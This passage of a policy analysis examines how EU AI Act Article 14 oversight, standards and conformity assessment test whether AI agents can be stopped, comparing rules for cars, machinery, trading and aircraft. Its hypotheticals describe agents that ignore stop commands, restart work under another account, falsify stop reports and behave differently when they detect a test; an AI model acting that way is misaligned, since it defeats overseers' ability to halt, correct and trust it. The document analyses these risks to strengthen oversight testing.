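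None of the headings mentions AI agents either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that any standard implementing Article 14 has to address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself. It also quotes the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, which predicted before the August draft that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The Act deliberately avoids rules for particular technologies, so the lack of a heading on agents isn't strong evidence for that prediction. The text on safe states will be a better test, because a standard written with simpler software in mind would be least useful for an agent there.

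### The international standards

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. It defines controllability as a property of an AI system that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in its functioning. The specification covers observing a system's state, moving it to a different state, and transferring control, including the resources a transfer takes and how to verify it. At the waterworks, for example, an operator who takes over a pump needs to know its current speed and needs the controller to release control of it.

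This definition is closer to the idea of accepting correction than most of the legal vocabulary is, because it treats control as a property of the system. It is also broader than Article 14, since the "external agent" could be another machine. If a program shut down a faulty controller, that would show the controller was controllable, even with no person involved. A system could also be controllable in this sense while its deployer had nobody on duty to control it.

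According to ETUC, ISO/IEC 42105 deals with human oversight, which the standard describes as human control and monitoring of AI systems. It offers guidance rather than requirements. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft from November 2025, with an enquiry that ran until 16 February 2026.

Neither document gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The European committee may build on international standards, but only where they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The Commission has turned down ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a basis for the quality management requirements, partly because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses. TS 8200 might supply useful terms and test methods for the oversight standard, but a provider that follows TS 8200 still has to show separately that its system meets Article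 14.

### Whether a standards body should decide

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being made. It argued that large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not see who was taking part or what they discussed. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to have consultants name their clients.

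The legal argument for access comes from two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission replied that these rulings apply only once the Official Journal has cited a standard, since a draft has no legal effect. It also said that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure covers agendas, minutes and participant lists.

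The Commission's other answer is that anyone can comment during the enquiry. People in a member country can do so without belonging to their national standards body, but the text is easier to get in some countries than in others. DIN sells the oversight draft from €105.20, whereas the Greek standards body put the whole quality management draft online during its enquiry. The shortened procedure weakens the Commission's answer further, because a right to comment is less useful if the committee can leave the comments until after publication.

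The Commission cites a survey of the committee's membership in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It adds that industry has the necessary technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. Both points are reasonable, but the survey's category of independents could include consultants with industry clients, and the Commission has no official figures of its own. The committee's list of members doesn't give their professional affiliations. It is also hard to tell from headcounts who has time to write the text. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. All four follow the committee's work, but the Commission concedes that the length and cost of the process still make it difficult for them to participate.

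Keeping better minutes wouldn't answer the objection about value judgements. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems in ways that protect fundamental rights. Human oversight involves several such choices. An engineer can measure how many rejections go out after the recruiter presses stop, but deciding how many are acceptable means weighing the applicants' interests against the vendor's costs. Deciding whether to freeze half-finished work or complete it also requires a value judgement.

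The Commission replies that EU product law has worked this way since 1985 and that public bodies keep control of the result. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful. She also suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

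That decision concerned whether the Commission was doing its job, a narrower question than whether a private committee should be making these choices. The Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the law's requirements. But the relevant requirements are in Article 14, which is vague on the points where the committee has to make a value judgement. If the standard let an agent send fifty more emails after being told to stop, the Commission might struggle to say which words of the article this breached.

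Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can instead write "common specifications" itself. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Common specifications would give the choice to a body with more public accountability, though not necessarily one better able to design a stop function. They would probably be a good fallback if the oversight standard avoided the hard cases. The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 rules on European standardisation, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

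## What conformity assessment checks and what it misses

Once Article 14 applies, a vendor that wants to sell a recruitment agent in the EU must first carry out a conformity assessment. The vendor does this assessment itself, so no outsider has to press the stop button before the tool goes on sale. Whether the vendor has to press it is harder to determine, because the answer is spread over two articles and several annexes.

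### Who assesses which system

The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns the assessment according to the kind of system. The 2026 amendment rewrote the part on products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider alone |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
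| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product names |

The recruitment agent and the waterworks controller both fall in the top row. No outside body examines either before sale, although the argument for a duty to respond is strongest for the waterworks controller. The Commission can move any of these uses to outside assessment without new legislation, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

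Whether a notified body has to assess a biometric system depends on the standards. If the draft standard on oversight isn't ready, the provider has to go to a notified body. If the Commission cites a standard but restricts the part on stopping the system, the notified body has to assess that part. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system.

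For AI in products, the European Union's amendment makes Article 14 part of whatever assessment the product already undergoes. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

This distribution of outside checks is odd if the worry is systems that don't stop. Under Article 14(5), nobody may normally act on a remote biometric match until two people have confirmed it, so these systems already require human confirmation. But an agent that rejects 400 people in a morning without human confirmation gets no outside check.

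### What the vendor has to examine

Under the self-assessment procedure in *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. The provider can do all of this without running the system, so any duty to show that the agent responds to a stop command must come from the rules on what the documentation has to contain.

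The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain, and two entries cover human oversight. One requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. The other requires detailed information about the system's monitoring, functioning and control, including those measures. Both entries single out technical measures that help people interpret outputs, and neither mentions stopping the system. A vendor could probably satisfy both with a good description of the dashboard, the stop button and the people who may press it.

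Other entries in the file are more promising. The provider must state what it designed the system to optimise for. If the entry says "vacancies filled by the deadline", a reader can guess when the agent might have a reason to avoid a halt. The provider must also describe how the system interacts with outside software, which should cover the mail service that keeps sending after the agent stops. Most usefully, the file must contain the metrics used to measure compliance with the high-risk requirements, test logs, and signed, dated test reports.

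Smaller companies may supply this documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. If the form replaced the test reports with a checkbox confirming that testing was done, the file would lose its most useful evidence.

### The duty to test

Those reports stem from the European Commission's *Article 9*, which requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems "are in compliance with the requirements set out in this Section". Article 14 is in the same section, so before the agent goes on the market, the vendor must test whether overseers can interrupt it. The vendor must also keep the reports in the file that it later examines. This is the closest the procedure comes to requiring somebody to show that the system responds.

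Reading a system's specifications doesn't produce a probability to compare with Article 9's probabilistic thresholds. This weakens an objection a provider could raise, that oversight is a matter of design which engineers can verify from the specifications.

But the provider chooses those thresholds, and Article 9 doesn't set the number of trials or the test conditions. A provider could press the stop button once under easy conditions, see the agent halt and sign the report. An authority that later found this inadequate would have to argue that the metrics and thresholds were not "appropriate to the intended purpose", as the article requires. Pointing to a number in a standard would be much easier.

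Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body also starts from the documentation, but it may demand further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. It may test again during its periodic audits. It gets access to the trained model only after exhausting every other reasonable means. This restriction need not prevent it from testing whether the agent halts, which requires a running copy rather than the model's parameters, though the parameters could help explain why the agent didn't halt.

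If a provider tests its system for a single afternoon and the notified body finds that test satisfactory, the body has no duty to repeat it. Annex VII requires a system whose training data breaches the requirements to be retrained before the provider can apply again, but it has no equivalent rule for a system whose training has left it inclined to avoid interruptions.

### Checklists and experiments on people

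Langer and colleagues expect assessors' methods for testing human oversight to fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor works through a checklist taken from Article 14, with items such as whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI and has had adequate training, and whether "there is a stop button". At the other extreme, researchers have overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a ranking, to see which helps overseers more.

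The paper, a position paper with no experiments of its own, argues that a firm can pass a checklist without its oversight being effective. Until concrete standards exist, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best available. Experiments would give real evidence, but they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. Results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether a firm should repeat the experiments after each software update or change of staff.

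Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. This approach can miss faulty stop functions, because the checklist item "There is a stop button" gives a clear result and so would never trigger an experiment, even if pressing the button left the mail server running.

Both methods mainly test the human overseer. Two of the three sample items concern what the overseer knows, and the third establishes only that a control exists. The experiments come closer to testing the system, because someone has to use a control and an attentive researcher would notice if the agent carried on. But the researchers are there to score the recruiter's decisions, so they would have no particular reason to keep watching for a second run an hour later.

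Official guidance also focuses more on testing the human overseer than the system. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that grew out of the country's regulatory sandbox. It proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment. For instance, an insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose, which is a good test of whether the doctor spots the error and enters the right dose. For interruption, AESIA asks the provider only for manuals describing the mechanism, although it also says that the powers to override and interrupt determine the level of oversight. Its most useful suggestion here is that deployers run acceptance tests to check that the system supports the Act's requirements. An employer could include the stop button in those tests.

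A risk questionnaire on the website MediaLaws (2025) asks whether a stop button or similar procedure can interrupt the system. An assessor who answers yes picks a risk level between 1 and 10. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) describes its checklist for EU institutions as an aid to reflection and improvement, and warns that it is not a formal compliance assessment tool.

Bauer doubts that a regulator can tell whether a person could really override a system. That doubt is persuasive for the recruiter, whose skill may also fade when the system works well. It is much less persuasive for the agent, because anyone with a running copy can press stop and count the emails it sends afterward.

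### What a test of the system would measure

The tester has to define a successful stop before the test, and an on-screen message saying the system has stopped is not enough. For the recruitment agent, a reasonable definition might be that no rejection leaves the mail service more than 60 seconds after the command, and that nothing restarts the work without permission.

| Measure | What the tester records | In the recruitment agent |
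|---|---|---|
| Stops that take effect | The share of commands that meet the definition | Stops after which no more rejections go out |
| Time to halt | The time from the command to the last action, including the slowest cases | An agent that rejects two people a minute and takes ten minutes to halt rejects another twenty |
| Actions completed after the command | Their number and kind | Emails that were already in the queue |
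| State left behind | Whether the records match what happened, and whether the logs survive | Applicants marked "rejected" who have had no email |
| Persistence | Whether the halt or correction still holds later | A reinstated applicant is still "under review" the next day |
| Behaviour under load | The same measures when the system is busy | Ten copies working through 800 applications |
| Behaviour after updates | The same measures on the new version | A new language model behind the same dashboard |

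An average stopping time can hide long delays. If 95 stops take one second each and five take an hour each, the average is about three minutes, even though no stop takes close to that long. The tester should report the slow stops separately and find out what they have in common.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's basic compliance task is to compile a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. A tester could use the same inventory as a list of places to check after pressing stop. The tester should take the counts directly from the mail service and the database, because an agent that falsifies its dashboard could also falsify its report of having stopped.

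The tester also has to keep watching long enough to catch delayed actions. A trial that ends after five minutes would miss a second run that the agent had scheduled for an hour later, and a trial of persistence may need to last overnight.

### How many stops are enough

Suppose each stop fails with the same unknown probability p, and that no trial affects another. The chance of n successful stops in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a run of n successes would be a less than one-in-twenty event. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

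p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Stops in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing 1% of the time gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically none |

A system that fails to stop once in a hundred attempts would still pass a test of fifty stops about 60% of the time, and passing doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in twenty. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, the vendor needs about 300 successful stops in a row, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

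If the agent fails once, the vendor can still support the same 1% claim, but it needs about 473 trials. It also has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. A vendor that repeats the 50-stop test until it gets a clean run has an 84% chance of getting one within two attempts, even if its agent fails 1% of the time. Article 9's rule that thresholds be set before testing helps prevent this, provided that the vendor keeps the logs of failed attempts in the file.

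The pump controller might need a failure rate of about one in 10,000, and testing that directly takes about 30,000 stops. If it has two separate stops, the provider could test each to a 1% failure rate with about 300 trials and multiply the two rates, but only with good evidence that the stops don't fail together. The 600 trials provide no such evidence if they never test both stops under the same conditions.

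### Why 300 clean stops can mislead

The calculation assumed independent trials, but software makes it easy to run the same trial many times. Suppose the vendor writes ten scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent stops, the vendor has really run only ten trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. If chance also plays a part within each scenario, the correct bound is between 1% and 26%. Varying the applications, the timing of the command and the state of the mail queue helps more than another thousand repetitions of the same scenarios.

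Test conditions can also differ from real use. Suppose the agent ignores one in ten stop commands that would keep it from finishing its task and obeys all others. The vendor runs 300 trials, mostly on idle copies because they are quick to set up, and only six trials interrupt unfinished work. The agent has a 53% chance of passing all 300. Recruiters press stop mainly when something is going wrong in the middle of a run. If 80% of real stop commands interrupt unfinished work, the agent ignores 8% of all stop commands, eight times the rate the test appeared to support.

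If the test interrupted this agent 300 times during unfinished work, the agent's chance of passing would be 0.9^300, which is effectively zero. But the vendor has to know which conditions are dangerous, and each condition it adds to the test needs its own set of trials.

The most difficult case is a model that can detect when it is being tested. If it behaves differently then, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, the trials measure only its behaviour under test, and running 3,000 of them instead of 300 doesn't help. Testers can make trials harder to recognise by using realistic applications, putting stop commands into ordinary runs, and testing in real-world conditions, which Article 9 allows, but these measures don't prove that the model can't detect the test.

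Test results for controls outside the agent are more likely to carry over to real use, because they depend less on how the agent behaves. If cancelling a password cuts off the agent's access to a database, it does so whether or not the agent suspects a test. The tester still has to check for other routes to the database, because an agent that behaves well under test might create a second account only in real use.

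### Whether such tests are worth the cost

Many providers are small, and testing 3,000 stops would be a burden for a vendor with six employees. Someone has to build and maintain realistic copies of the mail service and the database, realistic applications, and a way to check what happened after each trial. Physical systems are even harder to test. No waterworks will let a provider interrupt its pumps 30,000 times, so most trials have to run on a simulator, and the results are only as good as the simulator.

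The objection from context is at least as strong. The vendor can test the agent with its own mail service, but each employer connects a different one, perhaps with a different delay between batches, so the vendor's test doesn't cover the employer's queue. The same problem led Langer and colleagues to doubt that findings about overseers would transfer between workplaces.

Testing the system still takes much less human time than testing people, because a program can press the button and count the emails. If the tester watches each trial for 24 hours and runs 20 copies side by side, 300 trials take 15 days, nearly all of it machine time. A comparable experiment on people would need 300 recruiters. A workable answer to the context problem is for the vendor to run the large test and for each employer to run a short acceptance test on its own connections. Twenty stops by the employer can't establish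 a low failure rate, but they would very likely reveal a mail queue that isn't connected to the button.

Cost is a good reason to adjust the number of trials to the risk, as Article 9 permits, but not to skip counting and just describe the button in a manual. Experiments on overseers would still be necessary alongside a system test, since a button that works 999 times in 1,000 is no help if the recruiter never presses it. The tests that regulators use for vehicles and machines suggest that they could manage all of this.

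### Changes after the assessment

Trial results apply to the version the provider tested. Under Article 43(4), the provider must carry out a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical file don't count as substantial. The file must explain how the system will continue to comply through those changes and include the provider's tests of them.

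A vendor might plan for its agent to improve its rankings from recruiters' feedback. If the agent also learns from that feedback how to avoid interruptions, that change falls outside the plan, and the exemption shouldn't cover it. But a vendor that assesses its own system also decides whether a substantial modification has occurred, and it may not have noticed the change.

The rule for systems with a notified body fits this problem better. Under Annex VII, the provider must inform the notified body of any planned change that could affect compliance, and of any such change it "otherwise becomes aware" of. That wording covers behaviour that nobody designed. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment. Annex VI has no comparable rule, so the recruitment agent falls under the weaker procedure even though it is more likely to drift than a fixed face-matching program.

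A change to the language model is easier to recognise but may be just as important. If the model company replaces the model behind the vendor's agent, the vendor's 300 clean stops apply only to the old version. With an automated test, the vendor can repeat the trials on the new version before customers receive it. How much it needs to repeat depends on whether the stop mechanism relies on the model. A program that cancels a password works the same way with any model, but a stop that requires the model to obey an instruction needs a complete new test.

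Real use can also supply evidence. Providers must include a plan for monitoring their systems after sale in the technical file. The amendment replaced the compulsory template for this plan with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The template could sensibly include a record of every real stop command and what followed. If 200 employers each issue one stop command a month, the provider collects 2,400 results a year under real deadlines and load, with no artificial test for the model to recognise. However, these stops happen in live applications, so each failure affects people outside the company.

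### Whether the notified bodies are ready

The standards and the supervisory authorities were running late. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it also reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies.

To speed things up, the amendment lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, provided that an authority has checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this arrangement as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties for products begin. The article sets a deadline only for applying, so a body that applies late in 2027 may not know whether it can still assess AI in summer 2028.

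Each designation will use a new list of codes to specify which kinds of system a notified body may assess. Agents come under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Listing agents is useful because a laboratory good at checking image recognition may not know how to test whether an agent restarts itself. But the codes for types of use cover only biometrics and regulated products, because those are the only systems that go to a notified body.

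The AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises, and the Commission must have notified bodies carry them out on its behalf. If a model company builds a recruitment agent on its own model, the AI Office will supervise that agent once it is on sale. Before then, the company assesses it alone, as any other vendor would.

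## Vehicles, machines and trading software that must yield

Article 14 largely lets the provider decide how fast a system must respond to a person and how much effort the person may need to make. Rules for older technology are often more exact. For example, a driver must be able to override a car's steering assistance with no more than 50 newtons of force on the wheel (about the weight of a five-kilogram bag), which an inspector can check with a gauge.

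### Cars that assist a driver

UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations for the EU, Japan, South Korea and others. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. The driver must be able to override or switch off the system safely "at any time", and the effect of doing so depends on what the driver does.

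| Driver's action | What the system must do | When assistance may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Give up control of speed | Only after a separate action by the driver |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Give up control of speed | After the override, up to the current maximum speed |
| Steers | Give up control of direction, at an effort of no more than 50 newtons | No general rule |
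| Switches the system off | Stop assisting | Only after the driver deliberately switches it on again |

Article 14 has no equivalent of the last column. The waterworks controller that restores the pump speed a second after the operator changes it would break a rule like the one for braking, but might not break one like the rule for accelerating. The difference makes sense for cars, because a driver who brakes has probably seen a danger that the system missed, whereas one who accelerates past a lorry usually wants the assistance back afterwards.

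When the driver switches the system off, no other system that keeps the car moving or steers it continuously may take over automatically. A similar rule for recruitment agents would forbid starting a second run under another account after the recruiter presses stop.

The regulation also uses "shall" for what a system must always do, including in every relevant test, and "shall aim to" for what circumstances may sometimes prevent. Yielding to the driver is a "shall" requirement, while avoiding a detected collision is a "shall aim to" requirement. A car that fails to yield to its driver therefore breaches the regulation, but a car that has an accident does not necessarily do so.

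Manufacturers must apply to a national type-approval authority, submit a representative vehicle and show that it meets these requirements. They can't certify compliance themselves. The assessment combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents with tests on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring the system after sale.

The type-approval procedure also applies to two related regulations. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, likewise lets the driver override steering assistance by a deliberate action and sets the same 50-newton limit for lane keeping. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, during which drivers may stop watching the road. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130.

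Under Regulation 157, a driver overrides the system by braking harder than it does. Steering overrides it only above a certain force and duration, so that an accidental knock doesn't switch control to a driver who isn't looking. The system may also weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

### Cars that need no driver

A newer regulation, provisionally numbered 185, covers cars that do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, but it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object in a notice dated 30 July, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

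Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, says that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the authority reviews. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

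The draft takes the opposite approach to override from Regulation 171. Inside Global Tech gives the example of disabling the manual controls during automated driving to guard against foreseeable misuse. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposed amendment to the UN braking rules that would let manufacturers disable the brake controls while the car drives itself. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157, including its override rules.

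Disabling the controls is reasonable if the person in the front seat is a passenger who might grab the wheel in a panic, but would be much harder to defend if that person were a driver who remained responsible for the car. The requirement that the car yield seems to weaken as responsibility for driving moves from the person to the system.

That makes Regulation 171 the better model for high-risk AI. The recruiter overseeing an AI agent is there to catch its mistakes, even if the agent does the whole job, so the employer can't excuse the recruiter from supervising it.

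### Emergency stops on machines

For machinery, the basic standard on emergency stops is ISO 13850. Perez quotes its requirements that a "single human action" must trigger the stop and that the stop must "override all other functions". A companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
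- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Cutting the power at once can be dangerous, because a heavy spindle may then coast for a minute when its motor could have braked it in a few seconds, and a lifting magnet drops its load. Category 2 is useful for ordinary pauses, but it isn't enough in an emergency because it leaves the motors live and the machine can start moving again.

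The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The regulation sets no time limit for stopping, because a safe stopping time for a sewing machine would be impossible for a rolling mill.

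Two of its rules would help with AI agents. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment whose continued operation would be dangerous. The recruitment agent's vendor, whose stop button left the mail server running, would have broken the second rule if the agent had been a machine covered by it.

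ISO 13850 also sets a minimum reliability for the stop function, called performance level c. This allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, or about one in 38 years of continuous running. Engineers calculate the reliability from the circuit design and the known failure rates of switches and relays, then check that the finished machine stops. No such failure rates exist for a language model's response to a stop command, so a provider that relies on the model to halt needs the long series of trials described earlier.

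### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation has a separate rule for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which change through machine learning. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. In addition, "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery" to maintain its inherent safety.

The correction rule may be the closest EU law comes to requiring a machine to accept correction. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to save time by passing close to a packing table where people work. An emergency stop ends today's run, but the robot may take the same route tomorrow. The rule requires that somebody be able to change what the robot has learned.

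But the rule doesn't specify who must be able to correct the machine or how long a correction may take. A manufacturer could argue that a software update from its own engineers is enough, even if the warehouse supervisor can only switch the robot off. The words "at all times" count against an update that takes three weeks. The rule also covers only safety, so it wouldn't help if the robot learned to send all the heaviest boxes to one worker, unless this endangered the worker's health.

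The checks are stricter than those for most high-risk AI. Manufacturers can assess many ordinary machines themselves, but an outside body must assess systems that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to perform a safety function. The AI Act does not require an outside check of the AI controller at the waterworks.

The Commission must add oversight requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and it could use them to settle who may correct a learning machine and how quickly. Until then, the existing rule on correction will apply, starting in January 2027, more than ten months before Article 14 first applies.

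### The kill function in trading

Trading software resembles an AI agent more than a lathe does, because it acts by sending messages to other companies' computers. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". This "kill functionality" must cover orders at every trading venue to which the firm is connected.

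The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise it would have to cancel everybody's orders to stop one faulty algorithm. An employer that runs ten recruitment agents through one mail account would have the same problem.

The regulation doesn't define "immediately" in seconds, but it does require the firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This limits how many times an algorithm can repeat itself before anyone notices.

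The kill function cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted. In the recruitment example, it would delete the 150 emails still in the queue and leave the 250 delivered ones alone. Cancelling the waiting orders can still leave a firm at risk. If it has just bought €10 million of shares and its order to hedge them is still waiting, the kill function leaves the shares unhedged. The regulation therefore has a separate requirement that firms be able to shut down their trading systems without creating disorderly trading conditions.

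In August 2012, a faulty software installation at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers on which it was working properly. A kill function reduces the need for such dangerous improvisation because it lets people stop the damage before they understand the fault.

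The firm assesses itself every year, and no outside body certifies the kill function. Risk managers write up the assessment, senior managers approve it, and financial supervisors can ask for the details. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. It would make sense to repeat the kill command during that test, since an emergency is likely to come when the system is busy, but the regulation doesn't expressly require it.

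### Stops that have to come in stages

A refinery or chemical reactor may hold material that is under pressure or still reacting, so its operators plan the shutdown sequence in advance. Perez describes layers of protection in which an operator responds to an alarm, an automatic system closes valves if a measurement crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical containment handle any remaining hazard. Engineers commonly design the automatic layer so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state.

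The law regulates how an operation is stopped as well as the power to order the stop. When an American court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, federal law lets the people needed for the shutdown stay to carry it out "in a safe and orderly manner". US rules also assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. The plant's operator must show in a hazard analysis or safety report that its protections are adequate, and technical standards specify how reliably the automatic system must work.

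Letting only experts stop a system has a drawback, because someone else may see the danger first. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

A stopped train is also an obstacle to other trains. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back along the line at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and place small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop. He could then proceed cautiously, but if no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. An AI agent that loses contact with its overseer could follow the same rule and wait instead of assuming that it may continue.

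Perez explains that on current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. If an AI agent needs ten minutes to stop safely, its screen should therefore show that it has received the stop command and what it is still doing.

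A machine that has been stopped must also stay stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without the air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

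Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how to secure stopped trains. A much milder version of the same problem occurs when a recruiter stops an AI agent but a nightly job still deletes rejected applicants' CVs.

### Machines that overrule people

Some machines override a person's command for good reason. Perez cites Dekker and Woods on flight-envelope protection, software that can take control from the crew to keep an aircraft within safe limits. On an Airbus in normal operation, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can't bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees. The limit is based on aerodynamics and structural strength, which engineers can test beforehand but a frightened pilot may misjudge.

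Regulation 171 also requires a car to respond to a driver's inattention. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car must prompt them to pay attention. It must make the prompt more insistent within another three seconds, and begin a safe stop at most ten seconds later if the driver still doesn't respond. This can take up to 18 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 500 metres. If this happens more than once on a journey, the system must stay off until the car is next started.

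This doesn't conflict with the driver's right to override. The car acts because the driver isn't responding, and a driver who takes the wheel gets control back. Flight-envelope protection is a stronger case because it resists a pilot who is giving a command.

The case for letting a machine overrule people depends on the machine being right about the situation. In 2014, European regulators learned that blocked sensors could trigger an Airbus's stall protection when the plane was not about to stall. The protection could then push the nose down, and the pilots could not counter it with the stick. The regulators instructed crews to disable the protection in that situation by switching off two of the three air-data units. So people may still need a way to override a machine that is designed, with good reason, to overrule them.

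The Boeing 737 MAX had software that automatically pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The crew of the second aircraft used switches to cut off the trim motor, but they then had to adjust the trim with a hand-operated wheel and reported that it wasn't working. A right to override is little use if the person can't physically exercise it, which is the reason for limiting the force needed to override, for example to 50 newtons.

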